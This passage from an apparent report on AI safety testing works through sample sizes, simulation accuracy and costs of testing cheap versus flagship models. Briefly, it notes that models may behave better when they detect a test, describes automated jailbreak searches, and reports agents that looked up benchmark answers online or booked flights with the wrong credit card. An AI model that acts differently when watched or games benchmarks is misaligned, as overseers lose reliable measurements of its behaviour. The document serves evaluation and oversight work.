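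Simulation was most useful when behaviour changed a lot between models. For content violations that became at least 1.5 times more or less common, it predicted the direction correctly in 12 of 13 cases, compared with 7 of 13 for OpenAI's hard prompts. But over all 20 behaviours in GPT-5.4, its forecasts were no better on average than assuming the previous model's rates would continue. For a minor update to Luna, last month's measured rates might therefore be as good a guide as a simulation, but a new model tier has no earlier rates to use.

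Most of the largest errors came from differences between the simulation and the real product, not from changes in what users asked. If the simulation had reproduced the product perfectly, the largest remaining error for GPT-5.4 would have been about a factor of 2.5. The factor of 1.2 that OpenAI reported in its GPT-5.6 card measures only how well the simulation reproduces the product, because it comes from replaying GPT-5.5's conversations with GPT-5.5 itself. OpenAI couldn't check its earlier forecasts for GPT-5.5 because it had since changed the simulation. If the forecast for Sol is accurate to within the usual factor of 1.5, a billion turns would contain between 57,000 and 129,000 harassment violations.

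Replaying conversations also makes tests harder for a model to detect. When OpenAI's researchers asked GPT-5.2 to classify conversations, it labelled 5.4% of real ones and 5.1% of simulated ones as tests, compared with at least 98.9% of those from traditional evaluations. If a model behaves better when it detects a test, a larger sample won't correct the bias, so realism can matter more than sample size.

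Testing can still miss rare failures. OpenAI doesn't expect its simulation to measure behaviours that occur less than once in 200,000 messages. A failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations has only about a 10% chance of appearing in a sample of a million. New kinds of misbehaviour must be more common to be detected, because an audit may need several examples to recognise a pattern. OpenAI's researchers assumed their audit would need ten, so finding nothing new in about 700,000 real conversations ruled out only new kinds of misbehaviour more common than one in 35,000 turns. A slightly rarer kind could still occur more than 28,000 times in a billion turns.

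The published results cover little of the work companies buy cheap models to do. The main study used only Thinking models and excluded API, Enterprise and Codex traffic. OpenAI's forecast in the GPT-5.6 card covered only Sol. A company that plans to move its traffic from Sol to Luna could replay its logs through Luna and grade the replies, which would test Luna on the company's actual requests and system prompt.

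Outsiders can use public conversations instead. OpenAI's researchers replayed 100,000 conversations from WildChat, a public collection of chats from 2023 and 2024. Their estimates were off by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 when they used recent private data. The same approach would work on Luna through the API and give at least a rough estimate of how often it misbehaves in ordinary chat.

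When OpenAI replays agents' work, another model imitates the tools. Once that model had access to the original files and past tool responses, an automated judge could barely tell the simulated sessions from real ones. But these samples are smaller. OpenAI simulated GPT-6 Astra on just over 54,000 internal coding tasks. If a failure never appeared in those tasks, its rate could still be as high as one in 18,000.

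### Severity against frequency

Counting failures gives a rude reply the same weight as a workable plan for a pathogen. A critic of volume as a measure could argue that a capable flagship might do more damage in one conversation than a cheap model does in a year of minor failures. Expected harm depends on severity as well:

expected harm = sum over all kinds of failure of (rate × volume × severity)

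On an invented scale of harm, a cheap model that gives 86,000 abusive replies at 1 unit each does 86,000 units of harm. A flagship with a 0.01% chance of enabling a disaster worth a billion units has an expected harm of 100,000 units. If the chance is 0.005%, the flagship's expected harm falls to 50,000 units, less than the cheap model's. Nobody can measure a chance that small with confidence, so this calculation can't settle which model deserves more attention.

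The critic is right about expert tests of dangerous capabilities. A person planning an attack will look for the most capable model whose safeguards they can get past, and a billion extra customer-service requests don't create more attackers.

But volume still matters for severe misuse, because repeated attempts can make even a rare harmful answer likely. The relevant volume is the number of attempts attackers can make before the developer blocks them, which may be a tiny fraction of total traffic.

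Common failures can also be serious. In real use of GPT-5.4, OpenAI's graders flagged 3.7 of every 100,000 replies for unsafe help with self-harm or suicide, and 12.3 for prohibited sexual content involving minors. At those rates, a billion replies would include 37,000 flagged for the first reason and 123,000 for the second. Some would be grading errors, but the harm is serious enough to justify testing a widely used model on very large samples, even if it could never help anyone build a weapon.

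### Choosing the number of samples

A developer can set the size of a behaviour test by deciding how many failures of a given kind it could accept over a period:

clean turns needed ≈ 3 × expected turns ÷ acceptable number of failures

For a billion turns and at most 1,000 failures, this gives 3 million test turns without a failure, and for at most 100 failures it gives 30 million. If a price cut brought ten times as much traffic, both numbers would rise tenfold with the same limits on failures. If one failure appears in the test, the developer needs about 60% more turns to support the same limit, because the upper bound rises from 3/n to about 4.7/n. If the developer knows which requests are risky and how common they are, it can reach the same assurance with a much smaller test that targets those requests.

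A gradual release can supply the rest of the sample for failures that the developer can correct afterwards. If a model handles a billion turns a day, sending 1% of them to a new version gives 10 million real turns daily. A failure that occurs once in a million turns would reach about ten users in the first day, before the developer decided whether to continue. That may be acceptable if the model falsely claims to have searched the web, but not if it helps someone with a weapon.

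## What thorough testing costs and who bears it

Running 3 million short test turns on GPT-5.4 nano, the cheapest model in OpenAI's GPT-5.4 series, would cost about $2,800 at its launch price. Hiring a biologist to test the same model for a month would probably cost several times as much, and the biologist wouldn't charge less for testing a cheap model. A developer therefore saves less by testing a cheap model when people do more of the work.

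### Fixed costs and costs per sample

A simple model of the cost of a test is:

total cost = F + n × (r + g)

F is the fixed cost of experts, test design, red-teaming, outside testers and any release delay. The number of samples is n, the cost of running the model once is r, and the cost of grading one answer is g. A cheap model lowers r but doesn't change F. It usually doesn't change g either, because the grader is a person or a stronger model that costs the same whichever model wrote the answer.

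Suppose a tester runs 35,000 turns, about enough to catch a failure as rare as the harassment violations OpenAI forecast for Sol. At 1,500 input and 500 output tokens per turn, the test uses 52.5 million input tokens and 17.5 million output tokens. Neowin gives GPT-5.4 nano's launch price as $0.20 per million input tokens and $1.25 per million output tokens, so the test costs about $32 on nano. The same test costs $140 on Claude Haiku 4.5, at $1 and $5 per million, and $560 on Claude Opus 5.5, at $4 and $20.

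The table adds the other costs, using invented but plausible figures. Opus 5.5 grades every turn by reading the conversation and 500 tokens of instructions and writing a 200-token verdict. People then check 1,000 of the verdicts, spending two minutes on each at $50 an hour. Four specialists, paid $100 an hour, spend four weeks designing the test and attacking the model by hand.

| Cost | GPT-5.4 nano | Claude Haiku 4.5 | Claude Opus 5.5 |
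|---|---|---|---|
| Running the model | $32 | $140 | $560 |
| Grading by Opus 5.5 | $490 | $490 | $490 |
| People checking 1,000 verdicts | $1,667 | $1,667 | $1,667 |
| Four specialists for four weeks | $64,000 | $64,000 | $64,000 |
| Total | $66,189 | $66,297 | $66,717 |

Nano costs about a seventeenth as much to run as Opus 5.5, but a full test of it is less than 1% cheaper because paying people makes up at least 98% of the total for all three models. If people graded all 35,000 turns themselves, the grading alone would cost about $58,000.

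In larger tests, automated grading becomes the main cost per sample. For 3 million turns, grading with Opus 5.5 would cost $42,000, fifteen times as much as running nano. A tester could have nano grade all the turns first, for about $2,250, then send the 2% it rated most suspicious to Opus 5.5 for another $840. This would cut the grading bill by more than 90%, but Opus would not grade any failures that nano missed.

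Delay can cost more than all of these together. If a new model would earn $200,000 a day more than the one it replaces, holding it back for two weeks costs $2.8 million. Automated tests add little delay because testers can run them in parallel. Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2025), in *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, cut their testing time from weeks to hours by spreading the tests over hundreds of virtual machines. Adding people speeds up expert work much less, because a red-teamer often needs to see how one attack fails before trying the next. A developer in a hurry can therefore save the most time by shortening the human part of the testing.

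### Agent tasks and high reasoning effort

Running costs matter much more for agents. An agent takes many steps and rereads its history at each one. If a task takes 20 steps and the history grows to 50,000 tokens, the model reads about 500,000 tokens in total and might write 20,000. High reasoning effort also raises the running cost of single replies, because the model might write 20,000 tokens instead of 500. The table applies the same prices to these cases, without a discount for cached text.

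| Test | GPT-5.4 nano | Claude Haiku 4.5 | Claude Opus 5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 35,000 short replies | $32 | $140 | $560 |
| 35,000 replies at high effort | $886 | $3,553 | $14,210 |
| 5,000 agent tasks | $625 | $3,000 | $12,000 |

Grading the 5,000 agent transcripts with Opus 5.5 would add about $1,000, which is more than it costs to run nano but only a twelfth of what it costs to run Opus 5.5. Choosing a cheap model therefore saves the most on long automated agent tests. A developer that can afford those tests for its flagship has little financial reason to skip them for a small model, unless the test also needs an expensive model to imitate the tools.

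Published costs for testing AI agents vary widely. Kapoor and colleagues spent about $40,000 on 21,730 task attempts across nine models and nine benchmarks, or about $1.84 per attempt. A full evaluation averaged $13 on the cheapest benchmark, which tests scientific data analysis, and more than $450 on the most expensive, which tests website use. They didn't run Claude Opus 4.1 on the website benchmark because they estimated it would cost about $20,000.

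The software around the model can affect the bill as much as the model does. On the website benchmark, GPT-5 with one agent program cost $171 and Claude Sonnet 4 with another cost $1,577, although their accuracy differed by only two percentage points. More reasoning didn't reliably help either, since accuracy stayed the same or fell at a higher effort setting in 21 of 36 comparisons. A tester can't assume that the most expensive configuration is the most capable, so finding a model's upper limit may require testing several configurations.

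*Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* (2026) puts the median cost of running one agent on eight of these benchmarks at roughly $800, and the total for 242 runs at about $46,000. The second figure comes from a later version of the same leaderboard's records, so it doesn't independently confirm the first. Both figures may contain errors. *Silent Instrument Errors Reorder Agent Leaderboards* (2026) identifies three errors in the leaderboard, which the leaderboard's maintainers reproduced and disclosed. It also warns that a program that counts a call twice still produces a plausible dollar figure.

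Grading can cost more than running the model, even in agent tests. *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (2026), a community article on Hugging Face, describes PaperBench, a benchmark in which an agent tries to reproduce 20 machine-learning papers. Running OpenAI's o1 model on it costs about $400 per paper. The judge has to check thousands of criteria, so grading costs about $830 per paper with o1 as the judge, compared with $66 with the small o3-mini model.

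### Rising costs at the frontier

*The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) found that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score fell by a factor of about 5 to 10 a year. But the cost of running the best model on the same benchmarks rose by a factor of 3 to 18 a year, because the best models were larger and reasoned for longer. The study used prices from April 2024 to November 2025 and three benchmarks, covering science, mathematics and software engineering. The range for the best models is wide partly because only five to seven models set a record on each benchmark.

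If these trends continued, a test that costs $1,000 on today's best model would cost $3,000 to $18,000 on next year's best, but only $100 to $200 on a model next year that matched today's best score. Such a model is often small, so automated tests of small models should take up a shrinking share of a developer's testing budget, though the fixed costs won't fall.

Searching for attacks can cost far more than running a benchmark. OpenAI's automated jailbreak search for GPT-5.6 used the equivalent of more than 700,000 hours of computation on an Nvidia A100 chip. At an assumed rental price of $1 to $2 an hour, the search would cost between $700,000 and $1.4 million, roughly ten to twenty times the total in the worked example.

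OpenAI searched for jailbreaks with several methods, including reinforcement learning. The cost of such a search is closer to a fixed cost than a cost per sample. Once a developer has found a jailbreak on the flagship, it can try the same jailbreak on the small models for a few dollars. This would miss attacks that work only on a small model, which can be found only by a search aimed at that model.

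### What gets cut first

In April 2025, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had cut the time for safety testing from months to days, according to Semafor's *OpenAI slashes time given to safety testing as it races to innovate* (2025). *OpenAI cuts back on AI model safety testing* (2025) attributes the report to eight people familiar with the matter, who said testing was less thorough and had fewer resources. City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push* adds that some testers had less than a week, compared with six months for GPT-4 in 2023. One current tester called the change "reckless".

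When a reporter later asked about the story, an OpenAI spokesperson pointed to the company's newly updated Preparedness Framework, which puts automated tests before expert ones. More automation could explain part of the reduction in testing time without any loss of quality, but it doesn't address the testers' complaint that they had too little time for the remaining work. The reports concerned OpenAI's most powerful models and don't show how long the company tested its small ones.

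OpenAI gave four private red-teaming companies more than a month with GPT-5.6 in 2026, but Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026) found that some outside testers got days instead of weeks that summer. Testers often shared a single connection to the model, with a cap on requests, and reached the cap before they could finish a large test. The cap limits the sample size regardless of the price per token.

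Human trials are also easy to drop. In an uplift trial, one group attempts a dangerous task, or a safe substitute for it, with a model's help and another attempts it without. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) compares these trials with automated tests and expert red-teaming. Automated tests cover many subjects and are easy to repeat, but they don't capture how a person works with a model over many exchanges. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion and notes that current safety evaluations rarely measure how much a model adds to what people could do with ordinary tools.

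Trials that measure how much a model helps people are expensive mostly because of the cost of people's time. If 10% of people succeed at a task without a model and 25% succeed with one, detecting that difference reliably takes about 100 people in each group. If each person works for 40 hours at $40 an hour, the trial costs $320,000 in pay alone. Adding a third group to test a cheaper model costs another $160,000, even if the model's tokens are almost free. For GPT-5.6, OpenAI drew on earlier laboratory studies with human participants, which avoids this cost but can't show what a new model adds.

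Developers also save money by testing fewer levels of reasoning effort. For GPT-5.6, OpenAI used a single level in most of its tests of whether the model reasons about how testers will grade it. With six levels on sale, running a full set of behaviour tests at every level would take six times as many samples than testing at one. This is affordable for short replies from a small model, so customers can reasonably ask how many levels were tested.

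Finally, developers commonly cut repeated runs. *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* estimates that running each agent test eight times would raise the leaderboard's cost from $40,000 to about $320,000. It also cites a customer-service benchmark on which an agent's score fell from 60% on a single run to 25% when it had to succeed on all eight. A developer that runs each task once instead of eight times saves seven-eighths of the running cost but learns little about how consistently the model behaves.

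### Who pays

The developer pays for its own tests and gains from an earlier release, while users and the public bear much of the harm from a failure that testing would have caught. This gives the developer a reason to test less than would be best for everyone, particularly on a cheap model with a thin profit margin. Very high volume weakens that reason by spreading the cost of testing over more requests. For a model that served a trillion requests, the four-week test in the worked example would add less than a cent per 100,000 requests.

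Outside testers have no such revenue to spread the cost over. Chris Canal, who runs the testing company EquiStamp, told Axios that a client wanted a harder cyber benchmark built on unpublished software flaws. A serious flaw costs $50,000 to $100,000 on the market, where he would be bidding against governments. A benchmark with 20 of them would cost $1 million to $2 million before anyone ran a model on it.

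Academic groups face the same problem on a smaller scale. Gundlach and colleagues warn that rising costs make benchmarking too expensive for independent researchers and shift it to private firms, which publish only some of their data. Developers can help by giving researchers free use of their models, as OpenAI did for Kapoor and colleagues. But Lawrence Chan, formerly of METR, told Axios that testers who depend on developers for voluntary access "have to stay on their good side". Public funding or a legal right of access would reduce that pressure.

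Small models are much cheaper to test independently. A university group could run the 35,000-turn test on nano for less than the price of a textbook and grade the responses for a few hundred dollars. The main obstacle may be permission, because a provider's account monitoring could flag thousands of harmful test prompts as an attack. Developers could solve this cheaply by registering researchers' accounts in advance.

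### Cheaper test designs

The simplest way to save money on testing is to use fewer questions. For tests made up of fixed questions, *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* describes studies that cut computation by a factor of 100 to 200 and still ranked models in nearly the same order. One study reduced a general-knowledge test from 14,000 questions to 100 with an error of about 2%. This works because many questions give the same information about which model is better. But short tests are unreliable for finding rare failures, since a model that passes all 100 questions could still fail up to 3% of the time.

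Agent tests shrink much less, by a factor of about 2 to 3.5. The method keeps tasks that between 30% and 70% of earlier agents completed, because these best distinguish between models. This makes it poorly suited to safety testing, because it removes tasks that almost every earlier model failed, and success on one of those may be the first sign of a dangerous new ability. A developer that uses the method should add back a few of the hardest tasks.

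Automated auditors are models that look for problems in transcripts, and they can read thousands that no person would have time for. Kapoor and colleagues used one to search their logs and found agents looking up benchmark answers online and booking flights with the wrong credit card. They also found that one agent program contained examples from the test itself, which invalidated results they had already paid for.

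The researchers checked the auditor by reading a sample of the transcripts it had flagged. This shows how often its warnings were right, but to estimate how many problems it missed, people also need to read some of the transcripts it passed. Scoring programs can also be wrong. *Silent Instrument Errors Reorder Agent Leaderboards* reports that correcting a grader moved one model from ninth place to a tie for fifth, without anyone running the model again.

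Reusing a test across a family spreads the cost of designing it. If half of the specialists' $64,000 went on design, three models could share that half, and the cost per model would fall to about $42,700. The other half pays people to attack a particular model, and a developer can't share that cost unless it relies on a reference model. Reused tests also become less informative, because questions leak into training data and models improve until nearly all of them pass. A test designed around the flagship's weaknesses may miss those that only the small model has, such as losing track of instructions in long texts.

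Outside groups can share results as well as tests. A developer, a university and an auditor often each pay to run the same model on the same benchmark, then publish only a score. If the first group released its full transcripts in a common format, the others could regrade them or spend their money on new tests. For dangerous subjects, the group would have to withhold the harmful answers, which are the ones the test is meant to find.

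Screening saves the most expert time. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* quotes a developer's framework that requires in-depth testing if preliminary tests "cannot rule out proficiency in hazardous capabilities". The expected cost is:

expected cost = S + p × D

When every model gets a screening test and only some go on to a deep test, the average cost per model is the cost of screening plus the cost of the deep test multiplied by the chance that a model needs it. If screening costs $2,500, deep testing costs $150,000 and one model in five needs it, the average is $32,500, 78% less than testing every model in depth.

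The danger is that a model passes the screening test when it shouldn't. In the framework quoted above, the developer uses fine-tuning, agent tools and careful prompts in the deep test to draw out the model's full ability. A model whose ability appears only with that help could pass the screening test and never reach the deep one. Removing refusals and supplying tools during screening reduces this risk, and both are cheap on a small model. Setting the trigger well below the danger level reduces it further but requires more deep tests.

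A developer can check its cheap screening tests by running the full deep test on a few randomly chosen small models that passed them. If it does this for one in ten, the average cost in the example rises from $32,500 to $44,500. The results are evidence of how often the screening misses something, which the developer can't learn from the screening alone.
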